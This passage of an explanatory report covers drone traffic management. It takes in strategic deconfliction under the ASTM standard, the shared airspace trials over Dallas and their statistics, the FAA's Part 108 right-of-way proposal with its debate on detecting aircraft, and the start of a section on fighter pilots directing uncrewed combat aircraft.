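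Operators have to make the blocks large enough for the drone to stay inside them for at least 95 percent of its flight time. They can work out the width from three errors: in the programmed path, in how closely the autopilot follows it, and in the drone's estimate of its own position. If the errors are independent, their standard deviations combine as

σ = √(σ_path² + σ_autopilot² + σ_position²)

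With invented values of 2, 14 and 5 metres, σ is 15 metres. In a normal distribution, 95 percent of positions lie within 1.96σ of the centre line, which is about 29 metres here, so the block has to be about 60 metres wide. An operator with a more accurate drone can file narrower blocks.

Companies could instead exchange routes and let every service calculate the blocks. Each service would then need to know how accurately every competitor's drones fly, and might treat them all like the least accurate. When companies exchange blocks, only the company that files the plan needs to know how accurately its drones fly.

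### How a company finds its neighbours

A discovery service lets each traffic service find others whose plans might overlap its own. It stores only each flight's approximate location, its times and the address of the traffic service in charge. The companies request the exact blocks from each other directly, so no central database holds everybody's routes. InterUSS's *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization*, which documents an open-source version of the discovery service, gives privacy as a reason for this design. The search uses a coarse map, so it finds every flight that overlaps and some that are only nearby. Several synchronised copies of the service can run at once, so planning can continue if one fails.

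If two companies plan at the same moment, each may search for neighbouring plans before the other has filed, and so miss the other's plan. The standard solves this with a version check. Whenever a company files or changes a plan, the discovery service issues a new version number for it. A company that then files a plan nearby must list the current version number of every neighbouring plan. If one is missing or out of date, the discovery service refuses the new plan.

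### Two companies file seconds apart

Suppose two drones will cross at right angles at the same height, each flying at 20 metres per second. At the crossing, each flight plan includes a block of airspace 300 metres long, which takes 15 seconds to fly through. Both companies add 10 seconds before and after in case of wind or a late departure, so each needs the block for 35 seconds. Company A wants it from 12:05:00 to 12:05:35, and company B from 12:05:20 to 12:05:55.

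| Time | From | To | Message and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | A | Discovery service | Request for flights near A's route. Reply: none. |
| 12:00:01 | B | Discovery service | Request for flights near B's route. Reply: none. |
| 12:00:02 | A | Discovery service | A's plan, with an empty list of neighbours. Accepted as version A1. |
| 12:00:03 | B | Discovery service | B's plan, also with an empty list. Refused because A1 is missing. The reply includes the address of A's traffic service. |
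| 12:00:04 | B | A | Request for A's plan. Reply: the exact blocks and times, and version number A1. |
| 12:00:06 | B | Discovery service | B's new plan, 20 seconds later than the first, with A1 in the list. Accepted as version B1. |
| 12:00:07 | B | A | B's blocks and times, and version number B1. |

Company B has to replan because A filed one second earlier. Between 12:00:04 and 12:00:06, B's software compares the two plans, finds that they overlap for 15 seconds and delays B's flight. If a third company had filed a plan nearby in those two seconds, the discovery service would have refused B's plan again. Each company must activate its plan before take-off, which again requires the latest version numbers, so A's list must now include B1.

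The version check guarantees that B had A's latest plan, but not that B compared the two plans correctly. The discovery service does not compare them. InterUSS confirmed in an automated test that the service accepts a plan that overlaps two others if it lists the version numbers of both. If B's software made a geometry error, B could list A1 and still send its drone through A's block. Each company's protection therefore depends on its competitors' software as well as its own.

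### When a drone leaves its plan

A plan is always in one of five states, which determine what the other companies learn about the flight.

| State | Situation | Effect on other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The company has filed the plan without a forbidden overlap. | They plan around its blocks. |
| Activated | The drone is flying or about to fly. | They plan around its blocks. |
| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its blocks or has stopped reporting its position, but may recover. | They receive a notice and plan around both the original and the added blocks. |
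| Contingent | The drone can no longer keep to its plan. | They receive a notice and plan around new blocks that replace the original ones. |
| Ended | The company no longer needs the airspace. | The plan disappears from the system. |

Suppose a gust blows A's drone out of its block at 12:05:10. A's traffic service changes the plan to nonconforming and adds a block that covers where the drone may go. It does not need a list of version numbers for this, because the drone is there whether or not the new block overlaps another plan. B's service receives a notice if B's plan is nearby, and can request the current position of A's drone.

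Under the standard, company B's pilot or software then decides what action is necessary, such as rerouting or landing. If A's drone returns to its block, A's service removes the added block and the plan becomes active again. If the drone stays outside beyond a set time, the plan becomes contingent, after which it can only end.

The added block should be small, but a company that has lost control of its drone may have to reserve everywhere the drone could reach. If the drone has 10 kilometres of range left, that area is a circle of 314 square kilometres, large enough to disrupt every delivery company in several suburbs.

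TCAS computers coordinate their manoeuvres, but ASTM states that its standard does not cover last-minute avoidance between drones. When two drones are already close, A's may turn back towards its route just as B's turns to avoid it, and both may turn in the same direction.

The US network also started without the exchange of information about drones that stray from their plans. In September 2025, the US government's ICAO paper *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* listed this exchange as a capability still to come. Transportation officials told GAO that monitoring whether drones keep to their plans is a key function of drone traffic management. Treating the exchange as a later addition seems wrong, since plans protect drones only while the drones follow them.

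### From a trial to daily deliveries

The drone industry asked the FAA in 2023 to put UTM into operation, and the agency responded with an "operational evaluation" in North Texas. The evaluation covers flights in uncontrolled airspace up to 400 feet above the ground, according to the FAA's *Listening Session Industry*. ANRA, Manna, DroneUp, Zipline and Wing took part in the first live flights in shared airspace on 25 June 2024, as Butterworth-Hayes reports in *One year on*.

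The companies run much of the system themselves. Those that provide traffic services sign a data-sharing agreement and send representatives to two committees, one for operations and one for technology. The FAA and NASA attend as observers. Based on this experience, the FAA concluded that the industry can "effectively self govern" many aspects of such a system. Twelve service providers had signed the agreement by June 2025, and by January 2026 the evaluation included 17 service providers and operators.

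Flytrex and Wing announced in May 2025 that they had begun to coordinate their daily flights near Dallas. sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), a press release from Flytrex, gives the results for January and February 2026. The two companies made about 8,000 deliveries in Little Elm and Wylie, where their operations overlap. In Wylie, a Wing site is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. Both companies flew on 30 of 31 active days, with more than ten hours of overlapping operations a day, and the daily number of flights more than tripled from January to February. The companies say there were no airspace conflicts.

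### What 8,000 deliveries can and cannot show

The deliveries show that competitors can run the system every day without people arranging each flight. This is an achievement because earlier UTM work was mostly field tests.

The absence of conflicts is harder to interpret. In the ASTM standard, a conflict is an overlap between plans, and a service that works correctly never files a forbidden overlap. If Flytrex uses the word in this sense, zero conflicts means that the software on the ground worked correctly, but does not show how closely the drones followed their plans. The release does not report how close the drones came to each other, how often they left their blocks or how many plans the companies had to change.

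Even a record without collisions would be weak evidence of safety. By the 3/n rule, 8,000 flights without a collision show with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about one collision in 2,700 flights. If every flight had lasted 12 minutes, about as long as Wing's longest delivery, the total would be 1,600 hours. At that pace, ruling out a rate above one collision per ten million flight hours would take about 3,000 years.

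The traffic was also light. If the 8,000 flights on 31 days were divided evenly between the two areas, each area had about 130 flights a day, or at most 13 an hour. With flights of 12 minutes, two or three drones would be in the air over each area on average.

A rough calculation suggests that the companies would probably have avoided a collision even without the system. It assumes that each flight crosses the path of one competitor's flight at the same height, that the two drones reach the crossing at random times within the same hour, and that they collide only if they arrive within a tenth of a second of each other. The chance of a collision is about one in 18,000 per crossing. Over 4,000 such crossings, the expected number of collisions is about 0.2, and the chance of none is about 80 percent. The calculation ignores drones that follow each other along the same route or gather near the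 same restaurant, but it shows that two months without a collision could be the result of luck rather than good coordination.

The companies could learn more from how often their drones leave their blocks than from collisions, which are far rarer. ASTM has a service that monitors each operator's performance over many flights and notifies operators whose drones stray too often. The standard's 95 percent rule would allow drones to spend 80 of the 1,600 hours outside their blocks, so how far they stray and for how long matters a great deal.

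### From separate plans to a collision risk

ASTM estimates that separating plans in advance reduces the probability of a collision between drones by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The estimate depends mainly on how often drones leave their plans and how many operators take part.

The effect of participation is easy to underestimate. The system protects two drones from each other only if both take part. If a share p of the drones participates and all drones mix at random, the unprotected share of pairs is

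1 − p²

If 90 percent of drones participate, 19 percent of pairs include at least one that doesn't and are therefore unprotected, so even perfect planning reduces the risk only by a factor of about five. Reducing it by a factor of 100 requires about 99.5 percent participation. Wing and Flytrex can achieve this between themselves, but a city with many hobbyists and small firms might not.

NASA researchers have examined whether meeting the standard is enough to reach a given safety target. Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*, point out that the usual method for calculating collision risk was designed for airliners over the North Atlantic. It assumes nearly parallel routes, constant speeds and plenty of traffic data, none of which fits small drones. They propose calculating the risk from the blocks instead:

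R = Σ pᵢtᵢ / Σ Tⱼ

Here pᵢ is the collision probability for a pair of plans, tᵢ is the number of hours both plans are in use, and Tⱼ is the duration of each flight. R is the expected number of collisions per flight hour, which a regulator can compare with a target. The calculation requires a probability distribution for each drone's position, but the standard requires only that the drone be inside its blocks 95 percent of the time. Xue and colleagues therefore propose adding a requirement for the distribution, and assume a normal one in their analysis.

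They also conclude that companies should consider leaving buffers between plans, since the standard forbids blocks to overlap but allows them to almost touch. If two drones fly next to each other in the 60-metre blocks from the earlier example, their centre lines can be 60 metres apart. Assuming their sideways errors are normal and independent, the chance that they are within 2 metres of each other sideways at a given moment is about one in 700. A 30-metre gap between the blocks reduces this to about one in 100,000. To collide, the drones would also have to be at the same height and the same point along the route.

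The result for a whole city depends on which flights the researchers include in the calculation, so test cases have to be representative and complex enough. Realistic cases require operational data, but regulators want this data before they allow many flights, and companies can only collect it by flying. The flights over Dallas are one way to get it, provided that the companies record and share how their drones flew.

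### Testing a competitor's software

Each company relies on its competitors to calculate overlaps correctly and send their plans on time, so it has an interest in testing their software as well as its own. InterUSS offers an open-source test suite for this. According to CANSO's *2024 uncrewed operations have arrived* (2024), authorities can use it to admit new service providers and to monitor them continuously.

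The test software simulates a competitor. It files a flight, then has the service under test try to plan another flight through the same blocks, activate one there, or move an existing one into them. The service must reject every attempt to pass. Other tests send the discovery service plans with missing version numbers, which it must also reject. The US companies use this suite when a new provider joins. An FAA field test had already found automated testing effective, according to the FAA's *UFT Final Report*.

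The tests cover only the situations in the script. A test report InterUSS published for the US configuration lists two important groups of cases as "not tested": conflicts with a higher-priority flight, and conflicts with the flights of a company whose traffic service has failed. If A's service is down, B cannot request A's blocks, so somebody has to decide when A counts as unavailable and what B may do. The FAA's field test identified this as a gap in how companies had implemented the standard.

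The FAA reviews each provider's service and documents separately and, if satisfied, issues a letter of acceptance. The letter allows operators to rely on the service as protection against collisions between drones. Zipline and Wing received the first letters in July 2024, followed by DroneUp and ANRA in October. The letters covered the detection of overlaps between planned flights, not the safety of a whole delivery operation.

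Formal verification would also be useful. A model checker could test two or three traffic services against every order in which their messages might arrive, including cases with lost messages or failures halfway through a change of plan. Most of this work would not need assumptions about how a pilot behaves, which the air taxi proofs do need. It would also find rare sequences of events that a fixed script or two months of deliveries would be unlikely to produce.

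### NASA's simulation with stray drones

*Uncrewed Aerial System Traffic Management Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, by Petty and Ghatas, describes a NASA simulation of what happens when drones from different operators deviate from their plans. Five pilots took part at a time, three in one control room and two in another. Each flew one simulated drone and shared its plan through NASA's own traffic service. The autopilots and onboard computers were real.

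The pilots flew five scenarios. In the first two, every drone followed its plan. In the third, one drone had to make an emergency landing and flew straight across the path of another. In the fourth, a drone had to return home at once, and the direct route led through a closed area and possibly through other operators' blocks. The fifth combined both emergencies.

Once a drone had left its plan, onboard avoidance software called ICAROUS provided the protection. In the emergency landing, for instance, the drone in the way changed altitude while the landing drone moved sideways. The pilots reported little extra work. In all five scenarios, from the simplest to the worst case, their average rating for mental demand was between 3.8 and 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

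These ratings are weak evidence about a real emergency. The ten participants were NASA staff who already knew most of the software, and they flew the same scenarios in the same order every day. When some of them were ill or busy, researchers took their places and filled in the questionnaires too. Petty and Ghatas call the results exploratory.

Some drones skipped points on their route or flew into closed areas on the way home. The pilots wanted the display to show which aircraft had left its flight plan. They also found that warnings from the traffic service interfered with controlling the drone, so they dismissed the warnings quickly, with little time to read them. A warning that another drone is off course is of little use if the pilot has to clear it before reacting.

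The avoidance software also had the other drones' positions, but real delivery drones are generally not allowed to broadcast theirs by ADS-B. The simulation is therefore better evidence for combining shared plans with onboard avoidance than for relying on shared plans alone.

### Who gets the airspace?

Because the first plan filed has priority, companies have a reason to file early and claim more airspace than they need. A company with regular routes could file half an hour ahead, while one that delivers hot food may not know the destination until a customer orders. The food company would then always have to replan when their plans conflict. The ASTM standard sets no fairness rules, but it requires companies to keep records that could inform such rules later.

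The rule's main advantage is its simplicity. Computers can apply it in seconds without an arbiter, and nobody has to decide whether one company's delivery matters more than another's. In light traffic, the company that gives way also loses little time, only 20 seconds in the earlier example. The delays will grow as traffic does, and they will fall mostly on companies that cannot plan ahead.

A flight carrying urgent medical supplies is an obvious exception. A DroneUp product document describes two priority levels for the US network. An operator must justify using high priority to the companies' operations committee, and a high-priority plan may then overlap low-priority ones, even those of drones already in the air. This is reasonable if the committee rarely grants high priority, but it gives competitors a say in each other's operations. It also makes the missing tests for higher-priority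 flights more serious, because a drone that loses its airspace in mid-flight has much less time to react than one still on the ground.

Companies could also negotiate. *Strategic Deconfliction Performance TCL4* describes earlier NASA tests in which operators could sometimes agree to share overlapping blocks instead of replanning. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* lists priority, negotiation and fairness among its main topics. Until companies adopt such rules, the FAA could at least use the records to check whether the same company always has to give way.

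### Are blocks of airspace wasteful?

In the example, a drone about a metre across reserves a block of airspace 300 metres long for 35 seconds but is inside it for only 15. In *Next-Generation Traffic Control in the National Airspace System*, Daleo (2026) reports criticism that first-come, first-served systems are inefficient and will not scale to the expected number of drones.

At current traffic levels, the waste hardly matters. If each flight reserves a crossing for 35 seconds, about 100 flights an hour can use it at one height, while all of Little Elm or Wylie has about 13 flights an hour. At ten times the traffic, popular routes near shops and restaurants would start to fill up.

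Companies can then file shorter blocks with tighter times, which the standard already encourages. A drone that takes 5 seconds to fly through a 100-metre block would reserve it for only 15 seconds, including 5 seconds added at each end. How small the blocks and times can be depends on how accurately drones keep to their plans. Drones also stray outside smaller blocks more often, and the buffers that Xue and colleagues recommend take back some of the space saved, so part of the airspace that looks wasted is a safety margin.

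### Planning ahead or reacting in flight

A plan filed before take-off cannot account for a motor failure, a sudden gust or a helicopter responding to an accident. ASTM accepts this limit and expects operators to protect against such events by other means. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that Wing and Robinson Helicopter, a manufacturer of light helicopters, disagree about how much to rely on strategic deconfliction, which is planning ahead to avoid conflicts, and how much on dynamic deconfliction, which is resolving them in flight.

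Planning flights to avoid conflicts has clear advantages for delivery drones. Both companies know their routes minutes ahead, and one can delay a take-off by 20 seconds with almost no disruption. When planning removes a conflict, the drones do not have to detect each other or agree on a manoeuvre at the last moment, so their onboard software cannot mishandle it.

The case for reacting in flight is stronger with helicopters. A helicopter at 120 knots covers more than 18 kilometres in five minutes, so it can be that far away when a drone operator files a plan and still reach the drone's route five minutes later. At the time of filing, the helicopter's pilot may not yet know the destination. The ASTM standard can represent a crewed flight as a restricted block of airspace, but only if somebody with the authority enters it in time. Reserving everywhere the helicopter might go would stop deliveries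 over much of the city.

The two methods can also interfere with each other. A drone that dodges a helicopter may leave its own block and enter a competitor's, and if its operator can't quickly file a new plan without a conflict, the flight becomes contingent. The competitor then has to react to a drone that maneuvered correctly. In dense traffic, one helicopter could set off a series of such reactions, and it would matter most there that operators exchange information about stray drones.

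Planning and reacting are therefore better understood as two of ICAO's layers than as alternatives. Planning should handle nearly all conflicts between delivery drones, and onboard avoidance should handle the rest. Over Dallas, onboard avoidance between drones is still immature, so operators have to rely on planning more than they should.

Control is shared differently between a drone and a helicopter, because the helicopter's pilot usually files no plan with a UTM service. According to GAO, five of the 37 US drone incidents that the NTSB investigated between 2006 and October 2024 were midair collisions with crewed aircraft. The FAA's proposed rule would require delivery companies to use such services, but the rule must also specify which aircraft gives way when only one of them uses the service.

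## The US proposal on when crewed aircraft give way to drones

A right-of-way rule requires one aircraft to manoeuvre and the other to hold its course. Existing US rules base the choice mainly on manoeuvrability. An aeroplane gives way to a glider, and a glider to a balloon, which can hardly steer. Small drones flying under Part 107, the current US drone rules, give way to every other aircraft. In August 2025 the FAA proposed that, in much of the airspace near the ground, crewed aircraft should give way to drones flown beyond their operators' sight.

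Right of way resembles the implicit coordination of turns in collision avoidance software. The two aircraft exchange no messages, so each party works out its own role by applying the same rule to the same situation. Neither changes course if the party that has to give way cannot see the other, or if each believes the other has to give way. If both believe they have to give way, both may turn, possibly in the same direction.

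Pilots have great difficulty seeing small drones. An aeroplane at 120 knots and a Wing drone cruising at 104 kilometres per hour approach each other head-on at about 91 metres per second, so a pilot who first notices the drone at 300 metres has a little over three seconds to react. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) cites a 2017 study in which Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University modelled pilots flying near airports at 60 to 160 knots. The pilots' chance of seeing a small drone was far below 50 percent in every case, and well under 10 percent for drones like those many hobbyists fly.

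### A default with four exceptions

The proposed rule, Part 108, would cover deliveries, farming, surveying and similar flights up to 400 feet above the ground. According to FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, some of the drones could weigh as much as 1,320 pounds with their load. They would have "presumptive right-of-way", which means that a crewed aircraft has to give way unless an exception applies. A later notice, FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), lists four exceptions. The drone has to give way if the crewed aircraft is

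- broadcasting its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative device,
- in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports,
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or
- over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated of five categories.

A Category 5 area extends half a mile around any population-map cell with at least 2,500 people, according to the International Cessna 120-140 Association. Drones would also need equipment that detects aircraft that are not broadcasting, but only in these areas and in Class B and C airspace.

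The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost. Under the proposal, pilots could choose not to broadcast, but they would lose priority over drones in much of the country.

### Three encounters

A survey drone approaches a crop duster that is spraying a field in uncontrolled airspace, far from any airport or town. The crop duster has no ADS-B transmitter, because US rules do not require one for aircraft that stay low and outside certain airspace. None of the exceptions applies, so the crop duster's pilot has to give way. The drone's receiver picks up no signal, and the proposal does not require any other sensor. The pilot gets no electronic warning either, because drones would not transmit ADS-B (General Aviation News, 2025). The drone would carry lights and broadcast Remote ID, an identification signal, but GAO reports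 that the FAA did not design Remote ID for pilots to detect drones, and that its range varies greatly. Unless the pilot sees the drone, both aircraft hold their course.

In the second encounter, a medical helicopter with ADS-B is flying to a road accident. The drone has to give way, and it has the information to do so. One drone company told GAO that its aircraft detect such broadcasts a few miles away. A helicopter flying at 120 knots takes 90 seconds to cover three nautical miles, which gives a hovering drone ample time to descend or move aside. But if the helicopter's transmitter fails, the exception no longer applies, and the helicopter pilot has to give way but doesn't know it.

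The third aircraft is a private aeroplane without ADS-B, landing at a small airfield outside Class B and C airspace. The drone must give way here too, but it need not be able to detect the aeroplane. The main protection is a separate requirement that drones stay out of the way of airport traffic. This should work reasonably well close to the runway, because the drone's operator can plan around a fixed airfield. Further out, it is less clear which rule applies. AOPA asks when an "arrival" begins, and whether private landing sites count. If an arrival began three miles from the runway, priority would switch there from the drone to the aeroplane, with nothing visible to mark the change.

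| Encounter | Who has to give way | Can that party detect the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Crop duster without ADS-B | Crop duster | Only by eye, and seldom in time |
| Helicopter with ADS-B | Drone | Yes, if it receives the signal |
| Landing aeroplane without ADS-B | Drone | Not necessarily |

The helicopter encounter is the only one in which the party that must manoeuvre can be expected to detect the other. Over the field, the rule would be more useful for deciding who was at fault after a collision than for preventing one. The FAA itself raised a similar objection after an advisory committee recommended in 2022 that crewed aircraft without a position broadcast yield to drones. The agency told GAO that the recommendation ignored the limitations of low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, and of police and military aircraft authorised to switch it off. The four exceptions address this objection near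 airports and over dense cities, but not over farmland.

The FAA justified the stricter rules in Class B and C airspace by saying that low-flying crewed aircraft are concentrated there. AOPA replies that drones are arguably just as likely to meet non-broadcasting aircraft in other airspace, where ADS-B is not mandatory and crop dusters, seaplanes and ultralights are more concentrated. The FAA asked the public how often aircraft fly without ADS-B in controlled airspace below 500 feet, which suggests it had little data of its own.

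### Rules that change along the way

A pilot also has to know which rule applies at each moment. The zone around a single Category 5 cell would be little more than a mile across, so a helicopter at 120 knots would cross it in about half a minute. AOPA doubts that pilots could tell from the air when they had entered such a zone. It also questions why the number of people on the ground should determine which aircraft gives way. The FAA's reason is probably that a collision over a crowd can kill more people. That risk justifies better sensors on drones over cities, but it only weakly justifies changing a pilot's duties every few miles.

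AOPA reads the explanatory text as giving drones priority in "shielded areas" close to power lines, towers and buildings, even over aircraft that broadcast their position. On that reading, a helicopter inspecting a power line would not gain priority by broadcasting. The FAA argued that crewed aircraft cannot safely fly so close to a structure. *Part 108*, from the helicopter industry association VAI, disputes this, and a coalition of aviation groups says that crewed aircraft routinely work within 50 feet of infrastructure.

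### Who controls the drone

Under Part 108, a drone's operator would divide the work of today's remote pilot among software and two kinds of staff. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including training and compliance with the rules. A flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft in flight and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. The FAA would decide case by case how many drones an operator may fly at once.

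According to DLA Piper (2025), the coordinator would give high-level commands through an automated system instead of steering the drone. For example, the coordinator might pause a flight or send the drone home. Industry groups objected that this effectively rules out manual control. Losing manual control matters little to a delivery company with dozens of drones in the air, because nobody could steer them all. It matters more to a police department or an inspection company that flies one drone at a time and may need to improvise.

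In an encounter with a helicopter, the drone's software would normally have to make the drone give way. The coordinator might notice a failure, but probably too late to correct it. The operator would be accountable, much as Lacher and colleagues expect for automated separation. The crop duster's pilot, by contrast, has to watch for other aircraft, manoeuvre and answer for the result alone.

Part 146, a companion rule, would regulate automated data service providers, companies that would run services such as the one Wing and Flytrex use to compare flight plans over Dallas. The FAA would approve each provider and require its services to meet industry standards. An operator could buy these services or become its own provider. AUVSI, a trade association for uncrewed vehicles, wants certification to be optional for low-risk missions, according to Unmanned Airspace's *AUVSI recommends refinements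 to FAA’s proposed BVLOS rule*.

The FAA says these services could also help keep drones away from crewed aircraft. An Experimental Aircraft Association analysis quoted in General Aviation News describes drone traffic management as "strictly a drone-to-drone service" that is not currently compatible with air traffic control. A provider could still pass on ADS-B data about a helicopter, but it would have no data about the crop duster.

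### Who should pay to be seen?

The FAA counted about 3,100 comments on the proposal, and more than half of them discussed right of way. Many objected that crewed aircraft cannot in practice yield to drones, or that rules varying by area would confuse pilots. Others thought the proposed detection equipment was too expensive and unproven. The underlying dispute is whether the burden of avoiding a collision should fall on pilots, who would have to make their aircraft visible, or on drone operators, who would have to detect aircraft that are not.

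AOPA would keep the rules based on manoeuvrability and require every drone flown beyond its operator's sight to detect all aircraft, in all airspace. Many drones, unlike aeroplanes, can stop and hover. At least 17,000 US aircraft have no electrical system, so they cannot carry ordinary ADS-B equipment. AOPA accepts a few exceptions, such as a highly visible drone hovering beside a structure it is inspecting. Ambrose reports in *Rulemaking Watch* that the airline pilots' union, ALPA, also opposes shifting responsibility for avoiding collisions to pilots. Balloonists and paraglider pilots add that they can neither carry the equipment easily nor dodge a drone at short notice.

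Many drone operators welcomed the new priority because it would reduce their need for expensive sensors. Their trade groups differ on the rules for crewed aircraft below 500 feet. The Small UAV Coalition would let these aircraft keep priority only if they broadcast their position. The Commercial Drone Alliance would require all of them to broadcast, and would have drones continue to yield to those that do.

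The delivery companies Amazon and Wing disagree about sensors. Amazon wants every Part 108 drone to be able to detect and avoid other aircraft, including those that do not broadcast their position, and notes that the same equipment helps with birds and kites. Wing opposes such a requirement because it would add weight and complexity without enough benefit in every kind of operation. Each company's position suits its own aircraft. A one-kilogram sensor would add less than 5 percent to the weight of Amazon's drone, which weighs over 50 pounds, but about 19 percent to Wing's. Extra weight also makes a drone more dangerous in a collision.

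Wing's objection has some force where crewed aircraft are rare and nearly all of them broadcast their positions, but much less over farmland with crop dusters. A sensible rule could let operators do without the extra sensors where they can show that encounters with aircraft that don't broadcast are very rare. The burden of proof should be on the operators because they are adding the traffic and their drones carry no one who could be killed in a collision.

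### The questions the FAA reopened

On 28 January 2026 the FAA reopened the proposal for 14 days of further comments. It asked seven questions about electronic conspicuity, which covers ADS-B and any other equipment that makes an aircraft detectable by radio or similar means. The FAA wanted to know

- which alternatives to ADS-B are available and whether they warn the user when they stop working,
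- whether they serve the same purposes as ADS-B, offer other benefits or allow anonymity,
- how soon new devices could reach the US market once a standard exists,
- whether they should meet the performance requirements for ADS-B,
- whether an existing standard, RTCA's DO-282C, would be suitable,
- what disadvantages a malfunction warning might have, and
- what other methods could make crewed aircraft detectable.

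The answers to these questions affect whether the proposal could work, even though none of the questions is about who should give way. A pilot can keep priority with a cheap portable device only if somebody sells one. The FAA had already written a standard for a simpler beacon, the Traffic Awareness Beacon System, but GAO found that no manufacturer had produced it, partly because of the development cost. AOPA supports portable devices but wants them on the market before any rule depends on them, preferably with a subsidy like the one the FAA offered for ADS-B.

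Manufacturers generally called DO-282C a reasonable starting point, although commenters acknowledged that it does not meet all of the proposal's requirements. Wing pointed to the SkyEcho, a portable device designed to help nearby aircraft avoid each other rather than to do everything ADS-B does. Qualcomm, which makes communications chips, proposed combining the mobile phone network with a direct short-range broadcast. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association objected that the FAA had not defined electronic conspicuity clearly enough for people to comment on a standard.

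Most commenters favoured a malfunction warning. ALPA agreed but cautioned that another alert could distract pilots, or lead them to trust the device and look outside less often. Both concerns are reasonable, but pilots need to know when the device fails because, under this proposal, a failure would also change which aircraft has to give way.

### What drones can and cannot detect

GAO's February 2026 report compares the available ways for a drone to detect other aircraft. It draws on interviews with pilots' groups, drone companies, equipment makers and researchers, whose views may not represent their whole industries.

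| Technology | Detects aircraft that do not broadcast? | Main limitations |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B receiver | No | Hills can block the signal, and the position data depend on GPS |
| Cameras | Yes | Clouds interfere, and birds can look like aircraft |
| Microphones | Yes | Wind and road traffic can drown out an aircraft |
| Ground radar | Yes | Short range, and hard to move |

Drone companies considered ADS-B the most effective of these, partly because it also gives the other aircraft's speed. Pilots' groups preferred ADS-B plus a second technology, which could detect the crop duster and take over if somebody jammed GPS or a transmitter failed. Transportation officials told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft. This is hard to reconcile with a proposal that would let drones rely on it across most of the country. Better avoidance software,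 such as ACAS sXu, would not solve the problem, because it cannot avoid an aircraft that no sensor has detected.

Government tests in 2024 found that the signal from a portable transmitter depends on where in the cockpit the pilot mounts it, which way it points and how the aircraft is built. Each factor can weaken the signal, and the losses can multiply. If each of the three halved the signal's power, one eighth would remain. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so the detection range would shrink to about 35 percent of its original value. A hovering drone that would have detected the aircraft at 5 nautical miles would instead detect it at about 1.8. For an aircraft approaching at 120 knots, this would cut the warning from 150 seconds to 53.

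AOPA also found that the proposed portable devices would transmit only to other aircraft, while the FAA did not explicitly require drones to carry a receiver. A drone that got its traffic data from ground stations would miss these signals. A pilot could buy the device and gain the legal right of way over a drone that still did not detect the aircraft. AOPA suggests requiring a receiver on board the drone, which would be a simple correction.

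Even a perfect receiver only lets the drone detect the helicopter. It doesn't show the helicopter's pilot where the drone is or whether it has started to give way. A pilot who sees the drone may turn just as it does, and drones and crewed aircraft have no link like the one between TCAS computers to prevent this. The FAA wants all users of the airspace to share their positions electronically, with the first capabilities in place by about 2035. GAO recommended that the agency set the technical milestones its plans still lack, estimate the costs and decide who will do what, and the Transportation Department agreed. FAA officials said they had put their limited resources into the new rule and into waivers.

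### Where the rule stands

The FAA sent the final rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations, on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule's contents were not public, and the FAA may have changed the right-of-way provisions. After the second round of comments, Ambrose thought the agency might well reaffirm the priority of crewed aircraft, at least where they share low airspace with drones.

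According to DroneXL (2026), an executive order set a deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final rule, and the FAA missed it. Congress had separately given the FAA 16 months from publication of the proposal, until 7 December. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency missed that deadline too and that the rule was still under review the next morning. AUVSI called for immediate publication of Parts 108 and 146, whereas AOPA had asked for a revised proposal first. Until a final rule takes effect, operators need a waiver or exemption to fly drones beyond their own sight.

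Britain is at an earlier stage. Many of its long-distance drone flights use temporary danger areas or other reserved airspace, which the Civil Aviation Authority expects to become impractical as flights increase. On 30 July 2026 the authority published a plan for drones and crewed aircraft to share airspace instead, which Ryan (2026) describes in *UK Plans for BVLOS Drone Airspace Sharing*. The plan would combine electronic conspicuity, detect and avoid systems, and surveillance from the ground. Digital services would pass information between drone operators, pilots and air traffic services, a link that US drone traffic management still lacks. The plan creates no new requirements or privileges yet, and the authority still has to develop and test technical standards.

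## Fighter pilots directing uncrewed aircraft

The US Air Force wants fighter pilots to direct drones from the cockpit while flying and fighting in their own aircraft, whereas a remote pilot on the ground has no other aircraft to fly. These drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), are jets that accompany crewed fighters and carry sensors or weapons. The two designs are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. The Air Force has ordered both into production and wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032, as Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*. The F-22 will be the first fighter used to direct them. It has only one seat, so its pilot cannot pass the drones to a second crew member.

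### Four parties in control of one drone

| Party | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Fighter pilot | The drone's task, its limits and when to stop |
| Ground operator | The same, when no fighter pilot is directing the drone |
| Mission software | The route, formation and tactics for the task |
| Flight control software | The movements of the control surfaces and the engine power |

The two programs on board can come from different companies. In June 2026 the Air Force gave Shield AI a production contract for its mission software, Hivemind. According to Shield AI (2026), the Air Force evaluates mission software separately from the aircraft and can upgrade it independently, thanks to a government standard called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture.

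The Air Force can therefore replace poor mission software without buying a new aircraft. But errors can arise in how the mission software and the autopilot interact. If the mission software plans a turn for a light aircraft while the tanks are still full, the drone may turn wider than planned, even though the autopilot is working properly. An assume-guarantee contract like those in the air taxi project could specify which turns the autopilot guarantees at each weight.

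### From stand-in drones to a formation

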